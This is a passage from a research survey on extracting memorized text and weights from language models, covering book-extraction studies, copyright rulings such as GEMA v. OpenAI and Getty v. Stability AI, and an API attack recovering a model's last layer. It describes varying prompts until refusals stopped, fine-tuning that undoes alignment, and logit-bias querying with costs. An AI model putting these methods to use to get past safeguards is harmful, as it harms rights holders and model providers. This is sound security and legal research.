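In the first phase, the researchers gave the model the first part of a book's opening sentence or two and asked it to continue the text exactly as in the original. They moved to the next phase only if the model reproduced at least 60% of the held-back text in one unbroken run, for example 12 consecutive words out of 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers automatically varied the request until one version worked.

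In the second phase, they repeatedly asked the model to continue, without giving it any more of the book. They stopped when it refused, when it wrote a closing phrase such as "THE END", or when they reached a fixed number of requests. Some runs also ended early because of server errors.

### Measuring near-verbatim recall

A test that required an exact copy would reject a whole chapter because of one changed comma. Ahmed and colleagues instead measured near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall. Their program finds runs of words that occur in the same order in the book and in the model's output. It joins runs separated by only a few words and discards any that still have fewer than 100 matching words. If $m$ is the number of matching words that remain and $|B|$ is the number of words in the book, then

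$$\text{nv-recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}$$

Suppose a story has 1,000 words. The model reproduces the first 151 with one word changed in the middle, writes a new scene, copies a 60-word passage exactly, writes another new scene, and then copies the last 200 words. The changed word splits the opening into two runs of 75 words, which the program joins into one run of 150. It discards the 60-word passage as too short. The nv-recall is $(150+200)/1{,}000$, or 35%, although the model copied 410 words. The program also ignores repeated passages and can miss passages in the wrong order, so the measure tends to underestimate how much the model copied.

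For the first Harry Potter novel, Ahmed and colleagues obtained these results:

| Model | nv-recall | Longest near-verbatim run (words) | Requests to continue | Cost of second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

The paper's appendix lists slightly lower recall for the same book (92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%). Some of the difference may arise because the Books3 copy that Cooper and colleagues used ends with the first chapter of the sequel, and counting those extra words would lower the percentages.

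GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so its score is a poor measure of how much of the novel it had memorized. The researchers extracted more when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. They also obtained the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through the ChatGPT website, which they could not do reliably through the API.

The researchers warn against using these scores to rank the models. They chose different settings for each model to extract as much text as possible, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing just two settings could make a large difference.

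Most attempts on the other books recovered far less. Only eight of the 44 combinations of a model and an in-copyright book gave an nv-recall above 10%. Three of the eight were for the first Harry Potter novel. The other five were all from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reproduced 95.5% of *1984*, 70.2% of *The Hobbit*, 35.6% of the fourth Harry Potter novel, 32.6% of *The Hunger Games* and 10.1% of *The Catcher in the Rye*. It also reproduced more than 94% of *Frankenstein* and of *The Great Gatsby*, which are in the public domain.

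A low percentage can still be a lot of text. Claude's nv-recall for *A Game of Thrones* was only 5.6%, but that is about 16,500 words. By contrast, all four models failed the first phase on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel by Courtney Milan.

Runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cost more than $100, mostly because the model had to process so much text. The Harry Potter run used about 29 million input tokens to produce 118,000 output tokens. A run on Gemini 2.5 Pro usually cost less than a dollar.

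Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By November 29, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface, though this may have been a routine retirement. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

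### Does supplying the opening undermine the result?

One might object that giving a model the opening of a book and asking for the rest proves very little. Morris and colleagues raise a similar objection to extraction tests in general.

The objection isn't convincing here because the prompts contained too little information to determine the output. It is reasonable when a long prompt produces a short answer, but the Llama run began with part of one sentence and produced a 304-page novel. Ahmed and colleagues also supplied only part of the opening, and the models returned near-verbatim runs of up to 9,070 words.

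Lucky guessing cannot explain such long runs either. Even if a model had a 50% chance of guessing each token of an unfamiliar novel correctly, which is generous, it would reproduce a given 50-token passage only about once in a quadrillion attempts.

The models could not continue new novels word for word, as they should have if skill at writing English were enough. Ahmed and colleagues tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, which was published on July 31, 2025, after all four models had been trained, and every model failed the first phase. Cooper and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they tested four recent books rather than one, with prompts of up to 800 tokens. Together, these results make memorization the only plausible explanation for the long passages, but not for very short ones, which a model may well produce by chance.

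The need for a special prompt matters more for predicting how often extraction will happen in practice. Few readers would ask a chatbot to continue a novel 480 times, and Cooper and colleagues note that there are easier ways to pirate a book. The effort required may also affect whether a court holds the user or the developer responsible for the copy.

### Fine-tuning on one author's books

In March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that they had extracted text from books without supplying any of the books' opening words. They fine-tuned models to expand plot summaries into prose, which a company selling a writing assistant might legitimately train a model to do. In their earlier fine-tuning attack on ChatGPT, Nasr and colleagues had instead taught the model to continue a piece of text.

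Liu and colleagues cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words. GPT-4o wrote a summary of each excerpt, about half as long and with the events in the same order. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model from China, to turn such summaries back into the original text. They then gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data and collected 100 answers for each excerpt.

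They tested 81 books by 47 authors. For 15 of the authors, they fine-tuned the models on that author's other books. For the other 32, they fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami.

The researchers scored the results by book memorization coverage, the share of a book's words that fell within a run of five or more words also found in at least one answer. Because the summary in a prompt may quote the book, their program removed any five-word phrases that also appeared in the prompt.

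Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.36% and copied no more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, average coverage across the three models was 35.24% when the training and test books had the same author and 48.54% when the models had trained only on Murakami. The highest coverage was around 85% to 90%, and some single answers contained more than 460 copied words in a row. The models trained only on Murakami reproduced text by more than 30 other authors.

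The two experiments tested different books, so the higher average for other authors doesn't mean that Murakami's novels were better training material. Coverage was much higher for popular books, with a rank correlation of 0.704 between average coverage and the number of Goodreads ratings. The books by other authors included bestsellers such as *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*.

Control experiments tested whether the results were specific to Murakami. Five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave similar results. In a test on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels was about as effective, while fine-tuning on computer-written stories recovered much less text. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's original training data, which almost certainly included Woolf's novels but not the computer-written stories.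 On this view, fine-tuning on familiar text helps the model retrieve other text it memorized during its original training.

Llama 3.1 405B provides better evidence that the text was already in the weights before fine-tuning, because Meta released versions of this model from before and after alignment. Coverage reached 92.0% before alignment, with a copied run of up to 2,680 words, and was between 10.5% and 24.5% after alignment. Fine-tuning the aligned version on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

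Liu and colleagues also investigated whether the models had learned the books from complete copies or from quotations on the web. They searched two collections of web text, totaling more than 8 trillion tokens, for the longest copied runs. About 90% of the runs longer than 150 words had no exact match. But when they ignored differences in capitalization and punctuation, that figure fell to roughly 13%, so most of this text was available on the web in some form. Eighty of the 81 books were also in Books3 or Library Genesis, both pirated collections. This makes training on complete copies plausible but does not prove it.

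### The dispute over short matches

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) disputes the study's main figures. Cooper, who worked on both earlier studies of books, published it in September 2026 after people involved in current or possible lawsuits asked about using the fine-tuning results as evidence.

Cooper agrees that fine-tuning can reveal text memorized during earlier training, finds it "very plausible" that it could reveal huge amounts, and accepts the copied runs of hundreds of words as genuine extraction. Cooper disputes the coverage scores, especially the claim that a model can reproduce 85% to 90% of a book.

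The study counted matches as short as five words, far below the usual 50 tokens (about 37 words). Ordinary phrases, such as "she looked out of the window," appear in many books. The method also gives the model many chances to produce such phrases, because it collects 100 answers per excerpt, about 100 times as much text as the book. A single match counts everywhere the phrase occurs in the book. Cooper found that 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model had coverage between 20% and 51%, even though no answer copied more than 20 consecutive words from the excerpt it was meant to reproduce.

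The summaries can also make the original wording easy to guess. Suppose a book contains the sentence "Anna hid the letter in the kitchen drawer," and the summary says that Anna takes a letter and hides it in a drawer in the kitchen. A model that has never seen the book could easily write the original sentence from that summary. The program would still count all eight words as memorized, because the summary doesn't contain any five of them in a row.

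Cooper argues that the researchers should have run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how much coverage arises without memorization. The experiment with computer-written stories can't show this, because the test book was still *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the models had probably seen. Even so, that experiment raised GPT-4o's coverage from 6.3% to 19.4% while its longest copied passage stayed at 18 words. An increase in coverage is therefore weak evidence of memorization unless the copied passages also get longer.

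The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* includes the breakdown by match length that Cooper had found missing, and it mostly supports the criticism. In the Murakami experiment, 76.6% of the covered words appeared only in matches of five to nine words, while 5.6% were in runs of at least 50 words. Average coverage was 48.54%, so these long runs made up about 3% of the text of an average book.

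A few books do meet the stricter standard. Runs of more than 50 words from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. This is good evidence that GPT-4o memorized most of *Coraline*, but the average coverage scores cannot establish the same for books in general.

The current version also estimates how much coverage arises by coincidence. Liu and colleagues compared books with answers the models had written for unrelated books and found average coverage of 11.10%, so chance matches explain only part of the main results. But this comparison can't show whether a summary revealed a book's wording, because a summary of one book reveals nothing about the plot of another.

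To address that problem, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each summary resembled its excerpt and found that this had almost no correlation with the length of the longest run the model copied. This helps rule out leaked wording as the source of the long runs, but it is much less informative about short matches, which a detailed summary is most likely to produce. Testing the model on books published after its training would account for both chance matches and leaked wording.

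The two sides also disagree about whether the extracted text could replace the book. Liu and colleagues suggest that users could obtain substantial parts of a book "with little effort" and so avoid paying for it. Cooper estimates that the answers from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book. A reader would also need the original to write the summaries and to find the genuine passages, since the copied fragments are mixed with invented text and may be out of order. By contrast, the whole-book runs on Llama and Claude needed only the opening words and produced most of the text in order.

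## Whether model weights contain copies: GEMA v. OpenAI and Getty v. Stability AI

Researchers have extracted whole books from model weights, which raises the question of whether the weights are legally a copy of the works they can reproduce. Two European courts reached opposite results on this question in November 2025. On November 4, the High Court in London rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images that the weights of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, were an infringing copy of its photographs. A week later, the Munich Regional Court I held that two OpenAI models contained copies of the lyrics of nine German songs. The courts had very different evidence, which explains much of the apparent contradiction.

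### How GEMA obtained the lyrics

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The official text of the judgment by Munich Regional Court I (LG München I), *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), sets out the prompts GEMA's lawyers used. The lawyers asked the chatbot for the lyrics of a named song, then for its chorus and its first and second verses. The chatbot answered without searching the web, and OpenAI accepted that the lyrics of all nine songs in the case were in its training data.

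The chatbot's answers contained mistakes. It reproduced five of the lyrics largely intact, and the court relied on shorter passages for the other four. The chatbot gave the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" exactly but then invented a verse, and it gave only the first four lines of "Männer" correctly, a total of 15 words. The court found even those 15 words original enough for copyright protection.

OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked these answers by trying prompts repeatedly and by telling some of its custom assistants that they were experts who knew all song lyrics. To show that a user can make a model write almost anything, the company produced a puzzle of 13 small questions whose answers, joined together, formed lines from two of the songs. One answer was six times six, and another was "Neuer," which means "new" and is also the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup.

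The puzzle hurt OpenAI's case, because the court pointed out that the puzzle's questions steered the model to the words one at a time, whereas GEMA's prompts were simple and open. A song title does not contain the lyrics, so they had to come from the weights, as the text of the extracted books did.

The evidence for some songs is still thinner than the judgment suggests. The court wrote that training had taken the lyrics completely into the parameters, but for "Männer" the outputs show only 15 words of the lyrics, well short of the 50 tokens that researchers usually require. The probabilities the models gave to each word would have been a useful check. The thin evidence probably doesn't affect the result, because EU law also forbids copying part of a work.

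### Why the Munich court treated memorization as reproduction

German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if it can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The EU directive behind this rule covers copies in any form. LG München I therefore had to decide whether the weights fixed the lyrics and whether people could perceive the lyrics through them.

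OpenAI argued against fixation on the ground that nobody can identify a set of numbers in the model that represents a particular song. The court held that fixation does not require this. An MP3 file is still a copy even though it discards much of the original recording, and a progressive JPEG scatters the information about a picture through the file. It was enough that the model could generate likely sequences of tokens that recognizably reproduced the lyrics. The court did not decide how memorization works in detail.

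The requirement that a copy be perceptible was easier to meet, since anyone with a screen could see the lyrics by asking the chatbot for them. The court added that a copy can exist even if reading it takes special knowledge or full access to the parameters, though German legal scholars disagree on this point. On this reasoning, training a model to refuse requests for lyrics would not remove the copies from its weights.

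OpenAI also relied on the EU exception for text and data mining, which allows copying works to analyze them automatically for patterns, unless the owner has reserved the right. The court divided the process into collecting the training text, training the model and using it. It held that the exception can cover copies made in the first stage, which are necessary for the analysis, but not lyrics left in the finished weights, which serve no further analysis.

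The court added that if developers cannot prevent memorization with current methods, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works. This could matter far more than the ruling on the nine songs. Some memorization seems unavoidable in large models, so a literal reading would make the exception almost useless for training them, although the court also said that the exception applies to such training in principle.

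The court found OpenAI at least negligent because the company had known about memorization since Carlini and colleagues published their GPT-2 extraction study, which OpenAI had helped to check. OpenAI also argued that songwriters had consented by putting their lyrics online. Its own description of regurgitation as a "rare bug" weakened that argument, since songwriters could hardly have expected a rare fault.

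In July 2026, the same chamber extended its reasoning to sound in a case GEMA brought against Suno, a US company that sells a music generator. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, Suno's system cut audio into segments of about 10 to 50 milliseconds and deliberately discarded detail. The court again held that fixation in probability values was enough. Because the same chamber decided both cases, the second ruling is weak evidence of what other German courts will do.

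### The statutory test in London

SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains that Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked a connection to the UK, and its claim about outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts in question. The remaining copyright claim was about importing and distributing the model.

According to Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, section 22 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 forbids importing an "article" that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Section 23 applies a similar rule to possessing or dealing in such an article. Under section 27(3), an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty therefore asked the court to imagine that Stability AI had trained the model in the UK.

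Mrs Justice Joanna Smith first decided that an article need not be a physical object. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she relied partly on the Act's references to electronic storage. This favored Getty because it means a downloaded weight file can in principle be an infringing copy.

Getty lost on the next point, its argument that the weights were an infringing copy because making them had involved copying. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty did not allege that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. The judge held that an infringing copy must at some time have contained a copy. An earlier English case had treated a memory chip in a games console as an infringing copy for the moments when it held a copied game. Adde (2026) reports in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that, on the evidence in Getty's case, the weights had never contained or stored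 the photographs.

### How far the two rulings conflict

The Munich court compared lyrics with outputs and found that the models had memorized the lyrics. The London court did not have to make such a comparison, because Getty did not argue that the weights stored its pictures. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the Freelance, which is published by a branch of the British journalists' union, therefore overstates the conflict when it describes the Suno judgment as directly contradicting the Getty ruling.

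The finding in Getty's case that the model stored no copies does not hold for every image Stable Diffusion was trained on. In 2023, a team led by Nicholas Carlini extracted about a hundred near-copies of training images from an early version of the model, after concentrating on the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training data. These were a tiny share of the images, but a photographer whose picture was extracted could argue that the model stores a copy of it, which Getty did not argue.

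Such a photographer might win under the existing UK test. The Act defines copying to include storing a work in any medium by electronic means, which is close to the German idea of fixation. The English and German courts may still differ about what counts as storing. The Munich court found it enough that simple prompts recovered the work, while the London court treated weights as the product of patterns learned in training. Nobody has yet asked an English court to apply that description to a model that reproduces a work on request.

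Getty's theory is also much broader than GEMA's. GEMA had to show that each song was memorized, so its victory does not help a songwriter whose lyrics cannot be recovered from the model. If copying works to make a model were enough for the model to infringe, as Getty argues, the weights could infringe copyright in every unlicensed work used to train them, whether or not it was memorized.

Both cases went to appeal. Getty received permission to appeal on December 16, 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, online by early November 2026, reported that the Court of Appeal would hear the case that week. Getty's appeal does not include the claim about training, which it had abandoned. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the German case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in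 Munich. The Suno judgment was not yet enforceable when JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* appeared, and the court had not set damages.

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the German side of the dispute, since it has final authority over what "reproduction" means in the directive. GEMA asked the Munich court to refer its case there, but the court decided the case itself. In a separate case against Google, an adviser to the Court of Justice has suggested that the company could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Such liability would not by itself mean that the model's weights are a copy.

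### Weights as statistics and weights as compression

OpenAI argued in Munich that weights are statistics. Every training text contributes to the same parameters, and no group of parameters corresponds to a single song. The model calculates the probability of a particular sequence of words only when it processes a prompt, and the same prompt can produce different words on another attempt. A user's prompts can also supply the words of a text, as OpenAI's 13-question puzzle did, so producing a text does not by itself prove that the model stored it. *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a post on the technology-law blog TechnoLlama, also objects to the word "storage."

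The weights are too small to store most of the training text, which supports this view for that text. It would be wrong to call the whole file a compressed copy of everything used to train it.

However, the argument from averages does not apply to the few works that a model has memorized, and for those the compression view is much stronger. In information theory, a token to which a model gives probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to specify. Suppose that a model, given only a song's title, assigns 99% to each correct token of a 50-token chorus. Someone who has the model then needs

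$$50 \times \log_2(1/0.99) \approx 0.7 \text{ bits}$$

of further information to recover the chorus. A model that knew German but not the song might give each token a probability of one in eight, and the chorus would then take 150 bits. Both models received the same title. The difference of about 149 bits must therefore come from what the first model's weights retain about the song.

This calculation also shows why the puzzle was a poor analogy. Its 13 questions supplied the information, so a model that had never encountered the songs could have answered them. The other objections apply to ordinary compressed files too. An MP3 file produces no sound until software decodes it, and nobody can identify the bytes that encode a single violin. The randomness in a chatbot's answers comes from sampling, which an operator can switch off.

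The comparison with MP3 is imperfect. Someone who makes an MP3 means to preserve a particular recording, and any standard player can play it back. A developer usually doesn't want its model to memorize songs, and may not know which ones it has memorized until someone finds the right prompt. That is a good reason to limit damages or allow time for a remedy, but a weaker reason to deny that the file contains recoverable text, because copyright infringement does not generally depend on intent to copy.

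The compression view is therefore more convincing for long passages that a short prompt reliably recovers, and the statistical view for nearly everything else in the training set. It is hard to say which view better fits passages of 15 words.

### Why US courts did not have to choose

US copyright law defines a copy broadly, as an object in which a work is fixed and from which a person can perceive it, with a machine if necessary. This resembles the Munich court's test. But US law also has a fair use defense, which weighs factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market, so a finding that weights contain copies does not by itself decide a case.

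*Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in San Francisco in June 2025, illustrates this. Judge William Alsup assumed, as the authors claimed, that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of their books, but he still held that training was fair use. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave infringing copies to users, and Anthropic used software to filter its answers. The fair use ruling did not protect Anthropic's separate collection of pirated books, and the company later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement that required it to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

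Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled on fair use in *Kadrey v. Meta*, finding for Meta. Even with prompts designed to extract memorized text, Meta's expert could not get more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, notes that the ruling contains no analysis of weights as copies. Memorization mattered only as a possible source of harm to the market for the books, and the plaintiffs offered too little evidence of such harm.

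That finding fits the later measurements on Llama, which recovered almost nothing from Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The 13 plaintiffs in *Kadrey* were poorly placed to argue memorization. A plaintiff who wrote one of the few heavily memorized books would have much better evidence, although a US court might still find fair use, as Judge Alsup did after assuming the copies existed.

### Consequences for people who hold or publish weights

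If weights are only statistics, a weight file is lawful to store and pass on, whatever the developer copied to train it. The developer may still be liable for training in the country where it took place, and someone may be liable for infringing outputs, though an operator can address those with a filter. A developer could also train in a permissive country and export the weights. Getty's appeal seeks to close roughly this gap.

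If weights contain copies, each server that holds the file holds another copy. PPC Land reports that Suno kept its model on servers in Germany to serve German users, which led the court to find a reproduction on German territory. A company could move such servers abroad, but it would remain liable for infringing answers to German users. According to a law-firm summary quoted by The Freelance, the court also found that offering Suno's model in itself communicated the songs to the public.

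Publishers of open-weight models face the most legal risk under this view, because they can neither filter the output of downloaded copies nor recall them. People who downloaded a model could also be holding infringing copies. In the UK, a business that imports or possesses such a file would be liable only if it knew, or had reason to believe, that the file was an infringing copy. A published extraction study might give it reason to believe so.

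The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop copying the lyrics, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and to disclose information about its revenue. It also held that GEMA was entitled to damages. GEMA did not ask for the models to be destroyed or recalled. German law allows the destruction and recall of infringing copies, but expressly forbids those measures where they would be disproportionate. Destroying an entire language model over nine songs would be hard to justify under that limit.

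An order to stop can have a similar effect. OpenAI told LG München I that current research offers no way to make a model unlearn a particular text, and that it might have to withdraw its service from Germany. The court replied that OpenAI could buy a license. It also refused a six-month grace period, because GEMA had sent its formal warning a year earlier and OpenAI had said that training a new model takes about six months. In practice, a developer in this position can buy a license, retrain the model or withdraw it. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany by the time of the judgment.

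### Personal data in weights

Data-protection authorities have also debated whether models contain personal data, such as names and contact details. In a discussion paper of July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued that language models store no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only mathematical relationships between them. On this view, merely holding a weight file does not fall under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and people can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not for the model itself.

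The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a different approach in a December 2024 opinion. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both of extracting personal data about people in its training set and of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

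Extraction research is directly relevant to this test. An operator whose chatbot has produced real people's phone numbers from its training data, as ChatGPT did in the repeated-word attack, would struggle to claim that the model is anonymous. The Board also expects different levels of testing and resistance to attack depending on whether a model is available to anyone online or only to a company's employees.

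The Board says that if a developer processed personal data unlawfully, authorities can impose fines, restrict the processing or order erasure, including deletion of the model. A company that deploys someone else's model should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. But if the finished model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier violation does not make its later use unlawful.

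## Computing the last layer of a closed model from its answers

A deployed model's answers can reveal some of its weights, as well as text it has memorized. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's API to compute the whole last layer of two of the company's models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. This was the first time anyone had recovered precise information about the weights of a deployed transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models.

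### Why the answers reveal the hidden size

The last layer multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ to produce the logits, $z = Wh$. $W$ has $v$ rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and $d$ columns, one for each number in $h$. The vocabulary size $v$ is usually much larger than the hidden size $d$. In LLaMA 7B, for example, $v$ is 32,000 and $d$ is 4,096.

If $w_1, \ldots, w_d$ are the columns of $W$, the multiplication is

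$$z = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + \cdots + h_d w_d$$

For every prompt, the model can only mix the same $d$ columns in different proportions. Each list of logits has $v$ entries, but all the lists lie in the same space of only $d$ dimensions, just as points on a tilted sheet of glass have three coordinates but lie in a two-dimensional plane.

Suppose an attacker collects the logits for $n$ random prompts as the columns of a matrix $Q$. If the columns of $H$ are the corresponding hidden states, then $Q = WH$. The rank of $Q$, which is the number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed $d$. It reaches $d$ once the prompts have produced $d$ independent hidden states, provided the columns of $W$ are also independent. After that, every new logit vector is a linear combination of earlier ones, so the rank stops growing and the attacker learns $d$.

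Rounding errors complicate this by making every column slightly independent of the others, so the attacker uses the singular value decomposition, $Q = U\Sigma V^\top$. The singular values in $\Sigma$ measure how far the data extend in each of several perpendicular directions. With perfect arithmetic, exactly $d$ of them would be above zero. With rounding, the rest are tiny but not zero, so the attacker finds $d$ by looking for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next.

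Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open-weight models and recovered the hidden size of five to within one dimension. The sixth, GPT-2 Small, appeared to have 757 dimensions instead of 768. The model barely uses the other 11, so they were lost in rounding.

### An example with four tokens

Take a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden size of two. Its last layer $W$, which the attacker can't see, and its logits for three prompts are

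$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&5\\1&3&5\\3&4&10\\1&-2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden states for the three prompts were $(2,1)$, $(1,3)$ and $(5,5)$. The attacker sees only $Q$, but its third column is twice the first plus the second. The singular values of $Q$ are about 13.7, 2.7 and 0. Two of them are nonzero, so the hidden size is two.

The attacker can now use the first two columns of $Q$ as a substitute for the last layer:

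$$\tilde W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\\3&4\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}=WG,\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

With this substitute, hidden states of $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(2,1)$ give exactly the same logits as before, so an attacker can't tell from the answers whether the model contains $W$ or $\tilde W$. The singular value decomposition gives a substitute of the same kind, $U\Sigma$, with less rounding error.

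The attacker does learn how the tokens relate to each other. In both matrices, the third row is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is their difference. The attacker still doesn't know $G$, which has four entries here and $d^2$ in general. For LLaMA 7B, that is about one unknown for every eight entries of $W$.

Carlini and colleagues proved that more queries can't completely remove this uncertainty, because the earlier layers can compensate for a different last layer. But most models rescale the hidden state just before the last layer, which limits this compensation and in principle cuts the number of unknowns to about $d^2/2$. The researchers had no efficient way to use this limit.

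Companies often round each stored weight to one of a small set of values. This might offer another way to find $G$, because only the right $G$ would make every entry of $W$ one of those values. Searching for that $G$ is NP-hard in general, though particular cases might be easier.

### From five probabilities to all the logits

No commercial API returned complete logits. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. An attacker could use the bias to bring any token into the top five.

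Let $R$ be the token the model already considers most likely, and add a large bias $B$ to another token $i$. The API then reports

$$y_i = z_i + B - C, \qquad y_R = z_R - C$$

where $C$ is the same for every token in that query and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting removes it:

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

If $B$ is 10 and the API reports −0.1 for token $i$ and −2.4 for $R$, then the logit of token $i$ is 7.7 below that of $R$. One query can compare four tokens with $R$, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries for each prompt. An attacker who wants only the hidden size can save money by measuring just over $d$ tokens. The researchers also forced the model to repeat one token many times and read four logits at each repetition, getting answers to several prompts from one query.

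This procedure recovers only differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the attacker can't distinguish $W$ from a matrix made by adding the same vector to every row of $W$.

The attack still works if the API returns no probabilities, but it needs more queries. The attacker raises the bias on token $i$ until the model outputs it, and the smallest bias that works equals the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit. Binary search took about ten queries per logit. The best method took 3.7, compared with a quarter of a query per logit when the API returned five log probabilities.

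### What the attack recovered

OpenAI gave permission for the experiments and confirmed that the hidden sizes were correct. These are the costs Carlini and colleagues reported:

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
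| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For Ada and Babbage, the researchers chose the $G$ that best matched the extracted layer to the real one, then compared the two. The typical error was 0.0005 for Ada and 0.0007 for Babbage. A random matrix was off by about 0.02 on the open-weight models, so the extracted layers were very close to the originals. The researchers chose not to extract the last layers of the other three models, to protect the weights, and they deleted the data they had collected. Their often-quoted estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo is for the instruct version, and the chat version would have cost four times as much.

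OpenAI asked the team not to publish the hidden size of GPT-3.5-turbo, but Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had found the same weakness independently and published an estimate in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of log probabilities from a later version of the model. They had to correct for slightly different answers to identical queries, possibly because copies of the model were running on different hardware. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th.

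They nevertheless guessed that the true size was 4,096, because hidden sizes are usually powers of two and faulty answers can only make the estimate too high. From that they inferred that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token. The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650 much better than it supports 4,096. Some models have hidden sizes that are not powers of two, including Babbage-002 (1,536) and two of the original LLaMA models (5,120 and 6,656).

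### How much of a model this is

The last layer has $v \times d$ weights. In LLaMA 7B that is about 131 million, or 2% of the model. In LLaMA 65B, which has the same vocabulary and a hidden size of 8,192, it is about 262 million, or 0.4%. The share falls in larger models because the last layer grows in proportion to $d$, while each layer below it grows roughly with $d^2$. A larger vocabulary raises the share. In Llama 3 70B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the last layer is about 1.5% of the model.

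This layer can't generate text on its own, because it needs hidden states that the rest of the model computes. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it. The hidden size is more informative than one would expect from the layer's share of the model, because it is a clue to the whole model's size, which OpenAI and Google had kept secret.

The same measurements can also help customers, because the space that contains a model's logits is different for every model and changes when the last layer changes. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a customer could use this to detect an unannounced update or to show that a company is reselling someone else's open-weight model. If the logits change but the space stays the same, the provider may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers.

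### How the companies changed their APIs

The researchers write in a blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), that they had known of the method since 2020 but realized only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024.

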